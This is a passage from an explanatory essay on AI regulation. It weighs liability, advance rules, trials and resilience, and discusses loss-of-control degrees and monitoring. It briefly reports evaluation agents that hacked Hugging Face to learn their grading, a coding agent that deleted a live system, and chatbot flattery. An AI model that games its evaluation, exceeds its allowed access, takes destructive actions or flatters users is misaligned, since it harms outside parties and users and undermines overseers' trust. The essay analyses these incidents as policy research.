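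In many cases, Shavell finds it best to use both regulation and liability. Suppose half the firms could cause a harm of 100 and half a harm of 300, and all of them already take the precaution described above. A further precaution costs 2 and cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. It reduces expected harm by 4.5 at a dangerous firm but only 1.5 at a safer one. If a regulator cannot tell the firms apart and there is no liability, it should require the further precaution everywhere, because the average reduction of 3 exceeds the cost of 2. This wastes 0.5 at each safer firm.

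If courts make firms pay half the time, however, the dangerous firms expect the further precaution to save them 2.25, so they buy it without being required to. The regulator can then drop the requirement, which spares the safer firms a wasteful expense. A legal standard can therefore be lower when liability is also in force. If liability is too weak to change what the dangerous firms do, it has no useful role in Shavell's model, and the standard should stay where it was.

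### When the firm does not know what a court will require

In Shavell's model the two tools complement each other because firms may escape paying. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason, which applies even if victims always sue and firms can always pay. Under negligence, the rule they studied, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court decides after the accident how much care was reasonable, so the firm has to guess beforehand.

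The precaution in the earlier example costs 5. If the firm sees only a 40% chance that a court would blame it for leaving the precaution out, its expected payment without it is 10% of 100, multiplied by 40%, which is 4. That is less than 5, so the firm skips the precaution, although society would save 8.

Uncertainty can also make a firm too careful. Suppose it has taken the precaution, and an extra check costing 1.5 would cut the remaining chance of harm from 2% to 1%. The check would reduce expected harm by only 1, less than it costs. But if the firm sees an 80% chance that a court would expect the check, skipping it would cost 1.6 in expected payments, so the firm buys it to protect itself in court.

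A legal minimum can correct the first mistake but not the second. In a 1987 version of their article, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulators should set this minimum below the level they would choose without liability, because the fear of lawsuits still pushes firms above it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar result for cases where compensation can only be partial, as after a death or serious injury.

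Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of a technology for which nobody yet knew what reasonable care was. AI is now in much the same position. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the weaknesses of liability in Shavell's model also apply to AI. If a thief uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth. Harm to elections or public information may not injure anyone in a way that a court can compensate. These are reasons to have rules in advance, but courts can consider an unfamiliar harm without waiting for a regulator to write a rule.

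### Hazards that nobody knows about

A rule requiring the precaution that costs 5 works only if the regulator knows about the hazard. If only the firm knows, there will be no rule, and liability gives the firm half the incentive it should have, which is enough for a precaution that costs 3 but not for this one. If nobody knows about the hazard, neither a rule nor the threat of a lawsuit can make the firm guard against it until somebody discovers it.

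Economics supports monitoring and investigation here, as well as compensation. Imagine 20 firms using the same software, each with an unrecognised 10% chance a year of causing a harm of 100. On average they cause two such harms a year. If investigators trace one of these to the software and find a precaution, a rule requiring it would reduce expected harm by 160 a year and cost 100 a year. The investigation is then worth 60 a year for as long as the firms use the software. Compensating the victim would bring none of this gain unless somebody also worked out the cause.

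The value of investigating a failure depends on how often similar failures would otherwise recur. It is high for a fault in software that thousands of companies use and low for an accident that could happen only once. The value also depends on the size of the first harm, because there will be no later accidents to prevent if the first one destroys the whole industry.

### Trying a system before deciding

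A regulator can also learn on purpose by letting a few people use a system before everyone does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build an economic model of this choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that nobody knows how harmful a new AI system will be, and that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when developers are too optimistic about risk, even if courts work perfectly. A developer might believe that a precaution costing 5 would cut the chance of a harm of 100 from 4% to 1%, when the true figures are 10% and 2%. It would then expect the precaution to save 3 rather than 8, and would skip it even though it would have to pay for every accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly warn that liability could leave AI development to the companies that judge their own models the safest, however irrationally.

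The regulator could instead estimate the harm from each system and tax the system accordingly. But to get the right result, the tax must correct for the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asks, developers will claim to be more pessimistic than they are, because that would lower their tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limit on the number of users avoids this difficulty. The policy has two stages:

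1. If the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it allows only a trial with a limited number of users.
2. After a trial, the regulator looks at the results and either approves wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

The regulator chooses the size of the trial by weighing the value of the information against the harm the trial exposes people to. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because in the model they are all optimistic enough to use the whole allowance. Without regulation, developers might also run a trial, but it would be too large because they bear only part of the harm.

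For example, a system might bring benefits of 60 and be equally likely to cause no harm or a harm of 160. Full release would lose 20 on average, and a ban would gain nothing. A trial with 5% of the users would lose only 1 on average. If the trial reliably showed whether the system was harmful, the regulator could release the harmless version and gain 60 half the time. This approach, including the trial, would gain 29 on average, leaving aside any losses from delay.

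The result depends on being able to withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, it is justified under the model only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and the system in the example would not meet that condition. An open-weight developer can still run a trial on its own servers first, but it cannot withdraw the system once it publishes the parameters.

The model also fits emergent harm less well than it first appears to, because it assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial shows a small version of the final effect. Harm from a route-planning app may not grow that way. If one driver in 20 uses the app, those drivers may get home sooner by taking side streets, but if everyone uses it, the side streets may jam. Guerreiro and colleagues can represent this by assuming that only full release is certain to produce the information,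 but a small trial is then much less useful.

One remedy is to expand in several steps. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Koh and Sanguanmoo favouring limits that change over time when the regulator is unsure how firms learn. Guerreiro and colleagues' own model ends with the decision after the trial, although they assume that some uncertainty remains. A regulator that accounted for this uncertainty would keep monitoring the app after approval and keep the power to restrict it.

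More than 50 financial regulators have already adopted trials of this kind, called "sandboxes", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues regard as the sort of trial their model predicts. Glasswing is evidence that a developer may hold a system back voluntarily, but not that developers will choose the trial size that is best for everyone else.

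### The dispute over liability

Some legal scholars would make liability the main response to AI harm. Gabriel Weil, for example, wants strict liability for the most advanced systems, under which developers would pay for harm those systems cause even if the developers had been careful. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) sets out Weil's argument and disputes it.

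To show negligence, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil argues that this is impossible when harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If a system would earn its developer 8 and cause an expected harm of 10 that no precaution can reduce, a negligence rule would let the developer release it without paying for the harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay, so it would expect to lose 2 and would not release the system. To make that decision, it would only have to foresee that some kind of failure was likely.

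Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be negligent. Courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a medicine that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous system and then called its behaviour unpredictable. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions.

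This is a good answer to the claim that negligence can never apply, but it leaves developers unsure how much unexplained risk a jury will accept. Kolstad and colleagues showed that such uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much. Strict liability is clearer on this point, since the developer pays for the harm whether or not it took enough care.

For the largest harms, though, negligence may give the better incentive. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with assets of $5 billion whose system could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of the catastrophe, while better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance. The better measures reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion. Under strict liability, they reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. It will therefore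 not spend the extra $40 million. Under negligence, the better measures might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. If the developer were sure of this, spending the extra $40 million would spare it an expected loss of $50 million, so it would have reason to do so.

Ramakrishnan's most important objection, which applies to both kinds of liability, is that testing a system for dangers creates evidence that victims can use against the company. The results may show that the system caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never tested has fewer documents to hand over. Lawyers know this problem from toxic chemical cases.

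The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, its records may show that an attacker used it. If it lets anyone download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer the more dangerous form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can treat that choice as careless.

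Response after release depends on somebody finding out what went wrong. Regulators can require tests and disclosure from makers of drugs and cars. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face less outside pressure of this kind, while society relies heavily on them to discover the risks of their own systems.

Lawsuits can also make information public. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. Complaints against OpenAI over a user's suicide allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The litigation has made the company's testing a subject of public debate, whatever the courts decide. Liability may therefore discourage companies from looking for risks before an accident but force them to disclose information after one. Looking for risks beforehand matters more when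 a hazard could kill many people the first time it appears.

To improve the incentives, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or make directors personally liable if they did not hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to look for risks and to give outsiders the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 he thought they were appearing.

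Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which rule courts should apply, but neither has shown that courts alone can handle the response after release. A judgment can come years after the harm, and most cases settle before reaching one. Engineers who have to decide within hours whether to switch off a system need information much sooner.

### Matching the tools to the harm

Curl and Rozenshtein choose between prevention and response by considering who suffers a harm, how fast it happens and how reversible it is. All three factors favor prevention for a convincing fake video of a candidate in the last days of an election, so most of the effort should go there, even though a rule may also restrict some satire.

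Cases are harder when the criteria conflict. Suppose a bank's software overcharges 10,000 borrowers from one district by £40 a year each. The harm builds up slowly and the bank can refund it, which favours response. But few people will notice a difference of £40, and nobody will hire a lawyer to recover it. In Shavell's terms, the chance of a lawsuit is close to zero, so the bank has little reason to look for the fault, even though the overcharges total £400,000 a year.

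Curl and Rozenshtein's question about who bears the cost helps show this problem. Developers pay first for compliance with advance rules and typically pass the expense on to their customers. With response after release, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which is hardest for people who have little money or whose losses are too small to justify a case. Response may therefore work for a large company with a clear injury but do almost nothing for the borrowers.

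Curl and Rozenshtein advise applying controls early in the supply chain when something is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and closer to the user when the harm depends on the circumstances. The company that trained the bank's model cannot see what each borrower pays, but the bank can. A regulator could therefore require the bank to compare its charges across districts before it uses the software and every few months afterwards. If a later check found the overcharge, the regulator could order refunds for all 10,000 borrowers without waiting for any of them to complain.

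## The view that response and resilience should come first

People who put response first are more worried about harms that nobody has thought of. A regulator, for example, can tell a bank to compare its charges across districts only if somebody has thought of making that comparison. Supporters of this view want society to put most of its effort into becoming good at coping with harm from any source, and they distrust bans on things that might go wrong.

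### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, which his chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". For example, banning a medicine is anticipation, while having an industry that can invent medicines for new diseases is a form of resilience.

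*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay, sets out three premises of Wildavsky's book. The first is that nobody can remove all uncertainty. The second is that the same things can bring both safety and danger, so banning something dangerous may also take away some protection. The third is that a society stays safe only if its parts take risks, because people who never meet small dangers do not learn to handle new ones. Wildavsky concluded that safety comes from trial and error, with many people trying things on a small scale and learning from the failures. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that people know the outcome before they try anything.

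Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, say that anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy works without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but relies more on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations.

Suppose a town expects one disaster, which would cause 100 units of damage, and can afford either a flood wall or a well-equipped emergency crew. The wall prevents all damage from a flood but none from other disasters, while the crew cuts the damage from any disaster by 40%. If the chance that the disaster will be a flood is only 10%, the wall prevents 10 units of damage on average and the crew prevents 40. If the chance is 80%, the wall prevents 80 and is better. But if the chance of a flood is 80% and the wall has only a 40% chance of holding, it prevents 32, and the crew is better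 again.

Wildavsky's rule has the same form. According to Short, he preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had earlier allowed for another case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that when a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

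### What it costs to keep an old risk

Blocking a new risk can leave people with a worse old one. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives the example of nuclear power, where blocking new plants means people burn more coal and wood. The Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers* (1983) describes how US law encouraged this. Congress generally had agencies set standards for familiar hazards such as coal, which stayed in use, but had agencies screen new hazards such as nuclear plants before allowing them.

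The same problem could arise with a medical AI system. Suppose a region's doctors miss 100 tumours a year on scans. A new AI system would miss 70 if it is sound, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and would miss 200. The health service can introduce it now or first spend a year testing it, which would reveal any fault. Over ten years, testing first leads to an average of 757 missed tumours. If the service introduces the system now and doctors notice any fault after a year, the average is 740, so the delay does more harm than good. If nobody ever notices the fault, the average rises to 830, and testing first is better.

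Wildavsky's argument therefore depends on errors becoming visible during use. He thought history supported him because society had become safer even as new hazards kept appearing. Short replies that many of these hazards already existed and that scientists discovered them through careful monitoring. Governments did much of that monitoring, which is a more active role than Wildavsky seems willing to allow them. A rise in average safety also doesn't show that each new technology was worth its risks, or that fewer rules would have made people safer still.

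### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which people learned to control, and reject the picture of it as an impending superintelligence. Although they call AI "normal", they argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that institutions will have to react quickly to effects that nobody can foresee, and should not rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

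Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for resilience partly on disagreement among experts. Like Régis and colleagues, they doubt that anyone can reliably estimate many of AI's risks, and they note that forecasters' probabilities for a catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore favor policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for example through research funding and transparency rules for developers. The third prepares specific defences, including early warning systems and duties to report harmful events. The writers expect these three groups to be useful in any future. The fourth group includes the release of open-weight models and competition among regulators.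 They recommend it more cautiously because they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. With fewer models available, more products would share each model's flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s exploited this kind of shared dependence on Microsoft Windows. If the main defence is to keep a model secret, a single theft can defeat it.

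Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities may justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so restrictions can delay access by only a few months. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to control open-weight models and perhaps research as well. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, they note, even though bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

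### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to sit outside the AI model. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving away their passwords. The criminal might use AI to search social media, choose targets and write each of them a friendly email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is running a sale or a fraud, so the developer must either have the model refuse honest users or let it help some criminals.

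The target can protect itself without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the criminal sends 1,000 emails to the staff of several schools. A filter stops 900 of them. Staff click the links in 20 of the remaining 100, and their web browsers block 15 of the fake sites. Five people type in their passwords, but the schools also require a code from the user's phone, which protects four of the accounts. The criminal gets into one account and deletes that school's records. If the school has a recent backup and has practised restoring it, it loses a day's work instead of a term's.

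All these defences work equally well if the criminal switches to another model or writes the emails by hand. They also work if the sender is a malfunctioning AI agent, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach against AI systems that act against their users' intentions. Similarly, security updates fix flaws that any intruder could exploit, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences no matter who designed them.

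But the layers help this much only if they fail independently. Wildavsky set the same condition for backups, and Short calls it critical. If the filter and the staff both recognise fraud by its bad spelling, a fraudulent message that a model writes in perfect English will get past both.

Protecting a single point can also leave much of the harm in place. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI risk management, the levee breach in Hurricane Katrina led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. This supports spreading defences widely, but some harms reach people without passing through any outside defence. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night, for example, has no outside filter on its replies. The essay notes that long conversations can weaken a model's safety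 training, and the developer is in the best position to fix that.

### Adaptation and national advantage

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out a general version of this approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can discourage a harmful use, block its first effects or limit the damage that follows. For example, a legislature could outlaw fake election videos, broadcasters could check recordings before showing them, and officials could quickly publish corrections. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, which become less practical as more developers can build advanced systems.

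In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects accidents to become a permanent part of life with AI. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Jackson adds that a country or company that handles such accidents well can overtake one that got advanced AI first.

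For example, suppose AI brings the leading country benefits of 100 a year, but accidents cost it 95, so it keeps 5. A rival starts four years later with the same benefits and 5% lower accident costs, so it keeps 9.75 a year and overtakes the leader's total in the leader's ninth year. Jackson's charts, which are also hypothetical, show the same pattern.

The result holds only if accidents cost almost as much as AI brings in. If they cost the leader only 20 a year, the rival keeps 81 a year against the leader's 80 and needs more than 300 years to catch up. Even in the first case, the rival loses its advantage if it spends more than 4.75 a year on resilience. Jackson recognises that resilience matters more as accidents become more serious. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth, so his argument supports resilience more as insurance than as a way to win.

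### Freedom to release and release in steps

Some defenders of resilience want much less regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do. *Radical Optionality* describes the position of Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, governments would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards, but would not require approval for new AI systems. The R Street Institute (2023) similarly emphasises the professional bodies that draw attention to the risks of algorithms and set ethical norms for them.

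AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) uses Wildavsky's ideas to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It argues that a government committee cannot simply choose the right safety measures, because society has to search for them. It also concludes that open-source AI is essential to safety, since the parts of a system must face risks for the whole to adapt. That conclusion needs more support, because trial and error is safest when each trial is small and people can stop it. Thousands of companies may use the same open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

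OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has defended a more controlled form of trial and error called iterative deployment. The company releases a system in steps, watches how people use it and fixes problems before going further. In 2019 it published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse along the way. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are still fairly low. It added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted.

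This resembles the limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that the company judges the results itself and chooses the size of each step. Their model predicts that the company would choose steps that are too large.

Another weakness of iterative deployment is that it limits how many people are exposed to a system after release but doesn't protect outsiders from harm during testing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

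The incident also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that a system which broke rules to reach its goal would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The agents did fail in a test, which fits their argument, but the test was not isolated enough to keep the failure harmless. Early failures therefore have to be contained in advance if people are to learn from them safely.

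### What these authors want before release

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as action taken before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. A school, for example, has to make backups before it needs to restore them. They want developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information, and they want legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. They also support training models to refuse harmful requests, which deters casual offenders, and they regard tests for deceptive behaviour as a standard part of safety evaluation.

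By 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor also saw some value in evaluating models before release. They consider voluntary commitments to do so a fairly mild intervention, and say that evaluations, done well, could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. Defenders would use the results to learn which vulnerabilities to fix first, whereas a licensing authority would use them to decide whether the public may have the model.

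Jackson's recommendations include many built-in limits. Companies should cap how fast an agent can act, restrict what it can reach and install a switch that stops it. A cap on orders per hour, for example, would limit the damage if an agent mistakenly started placing thousands of orders for one part. People who let an agent manage their money should keep a separate account that it cannot access. Power and water companies should keep ways of working without AI, and data centres should be able to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others.

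Defenders of advance controls also favour general limits like these, so the two camps agree on more than is apparent from their slogans. They disagree about who should set the limits and whether a government should be able to keep a model off the market.

### Who pays for the lessons

Short's main moral objection to Wildavsky is that trial and error helps society as a whole while particular people suffer from its errors. Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms and paid little attention to how they were distributed. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn from mistakes, since companies and governments often cut corners or hide information.

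Wildavsky's defenders can reply that caution also harms people, such as patients whose tumours doctors miss while a useful system spends an unnecessary year in testing. These people are harder to identify than those whom a faulty system harms. AEI adds that Wildavsky explicitly denied that individuals must give up life or limb for the collective. These replies justify taking some risks, but they do not explain why the people who are harmed should bear the losses alone. A society that benefits from the lessons of a failure could compensate them, but liability law does so only in part.

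A similar problem is who pays for the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which are not committing the crimes. But schools, which are not committing them either, have to buy the filters and keep the backups. Narayanan and Kapoor want public investment to help schools, hospitals and other organisations that lack the capacity to defend themselves. They admit that the US government's record on such spending is poor, and blame a political system with too many veto points and procedures.

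### Slow harms and fast attackers

Resilience is hardest to apply when nobody can tell that harm is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media. People can usually trace a crash caused by failed brakes to the car's manufacturer, but it is extremely hard to show what part years of social media use played in a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree.

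Their answer is to gather evidence early, through disclosure rules, monitoring and research on how people use AI. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports and so misses whatever journalists do not cover. In their 2025 guide, they also said they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse harms. Better evidence would help, but somebody still has to decide what to measure before the harm is obvious, which requires some of the foresight that this view is meant to make unnecessary.

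The other difficulty is speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to reorganise their work before they can use it well. They acknowledge that this gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising anything. For that protection, they rely on defenders having better tools than attackers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders most, since defenders can examine their own systems from the inside. But in the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

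A flaw remains dangerous until somebody installs the fix. If attackers can use a new model within a week and a school takes two years to replace its old server, the school is exposed for most of those two years, even if a better-funded organisation could fix the same problem in a day. Delaying the model's release by three months would not protect the school, but it would help a hospital that could install the fix in two months. The value of a short delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders can use it.

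Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it "must become central". They want a broad range of defences, including work on making AI systems follow human intentions, and they think institutions need serious reform. This is a reason to start quickly, but it also implies that much of the protection does not yet exist. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the whole framework correct unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

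## The view that response comes too late for the worst harms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He fears that this process could become too fast for people to understand and control the systems. He and others therefore doubt that society can rely on correcting mistakes after they happen, because some may leave no chance to correct them.

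### Three conditions for learning from a failure

To learn from a failure, a society needs people who are still able to act, a cause they can trace and enough time to make a correction. All three were present after the Apollo 1 fire, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use as an example in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The fire killed all three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. They built a new spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

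A harm can happen too fast for anyone to respond in time. Suppose a fault makes a pension fund's trading agent lose £2 million a minute, and the staff need ten minutes to notice and stop it. The fund loses £20 million before they stop it. But the staff are still there and have records of what the agent did, so they can prevent a second loss by leaving it switched off until they have fixed the fault.

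Whether a response comes in time also depends on who has to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A harm that spread over six months would give the fund's staff plenty of time to act, but it could be over before a legislature passed a law.

Irreversible harm can happen slowly, and people can often still learn from it. If an AI agent deletes a museum's only recordings of a dead language, nobody can recover them, but other museums can start copying their own recordings. Learning becomes impossible only if the harm reaches everyone who could have used the lesson. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, after which humanity could not improve its safeguards.

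The argument from irreversibility is very strong for a small class of harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who predicts an irreversible loss to explain why realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. A country left without electricity for a year after a cyberattack would suffer terribly, but it might still repair the grid.

The same paper multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it would be permanent. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and one in ten catastrophes would be permanent, the chance of a permanent one is 0.2%. Better emergency response might halve the overall chance to 1% by stopping only recoverable catastrophes. The chance of a permanent one would still be 0.2%, so success against recoverable catastrophes is weak evidence of safety from permanent ones.

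### How loss of control differs by degree

Loss of control over AI can remove all three conditions, but the term covers events of very different severity. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect such events, uses the three degrees of loss of control proposed in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

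| Degree | The event | What response can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Causes harm that people can contain at low cost | Contain the harm, find the cause and correct it |
| Bounded loss of control | Causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain | Limit the damage, if people act in time |
| Strict loss of control | Causes damage of the greatest severity, permanently | Nothing once it has happened |

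A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services probably belongs in the first row. One of the company's coding agents, assigned to fix a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution. The outage lasted 13 hours, after which the company could carry on as before.

The cause of a model's misbehaviour can be hard to trace. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Their example is the flattery that chatbots were still producing in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. Logs can show what an agent did and which barriers failed, so this argument is too pessimistic about some investigations. But logs may not explain why the agent did it, and without that explanation a developer cannot be sure that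 its next model will behave differently.

### When monitoring cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely it spreads. They then prove that if an action is irreversible and no reviewer can intercept it, only prevention, not detection, can bring the risk of extreme harm within an acceptable limit.

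If an agent that controls laboratory equipment has a 1% chance each year of doing something irreversible, the chance over ten years is 9.6%. An alarm that rings after the event doesn't lower that chance. Disconnecting the most dangerous machine might lower the yearly chance to 0.1% and the ten-year chance to 1%. Nagaraj and Lee add that completely removing a dangerous ability keeps working however capable AI becomes, whereas detection must improve as attackers do.

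The ten-year chance depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can intercept the action. If the machine held every order for a day and a reviewer stopped 80% of the dangerous ones, the chance would fall to about 2%. This arrangement combines a control set in advance, the delay, with a reviewer's response to what the agent has ordered.

The proof therefore shows that response alone is not enough when nobody can step in before an action becomes final. It does not show that advance controls are enough, because the laboratory still has to know which machine is dangerous, and the 1% that remains after disconnecting it may come from a machine everyone considered harmless.

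### Stricter gates before training and release

Some people who accept the argument believe developers can build advanced AI safely, but want stricter gates, which are points where a developer must meet a requirement before continuing.

At a technology conference in Singapore in 2026, Stuart Russell argued that developers should provide evidence before release that their AI systems are safe enough, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, he said that after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand a shutdown and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted.

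Russell's warning applies even to an AI disaster that humanity would survive and could learn from, such as one on the scale of Chernobyl. He worries that society would suffer enormous harm in learning the lesson and then lose the benefits of the technology as well.

His proposal matters most when test results are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators find signs that a model might help an attacker disable a power grid, but cannot confirm that it would. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove danger, but must wait if the developer has to prove safety. Emergent risks will often leave this kind of doubt, so the burden of proof may affect more decisions than the choice of tests.

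Amodei proposed more detailed gates in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wants a law to require the following:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or start using it internally. They also disclose serious incidents.
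2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block its release, and also its training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones.
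5. Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use is important because a check at release can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before a decision about public release could have stopped them.

The waiting period is meant to restore the time people need to learn. Suppose evaluators take 30 days to find a hidden fault in a model, and the model can help build its successor in 20. Without a wait, the fault could pass into the successor ten days before anyone found it. With a 14-day wait, the successor would be ready on day 34, four days after the evaluators found the fault. If they needed 40 days, the same wait would be too short.

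Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. These are substantial steps for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. But Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that ignored the rules could put the public at risk.

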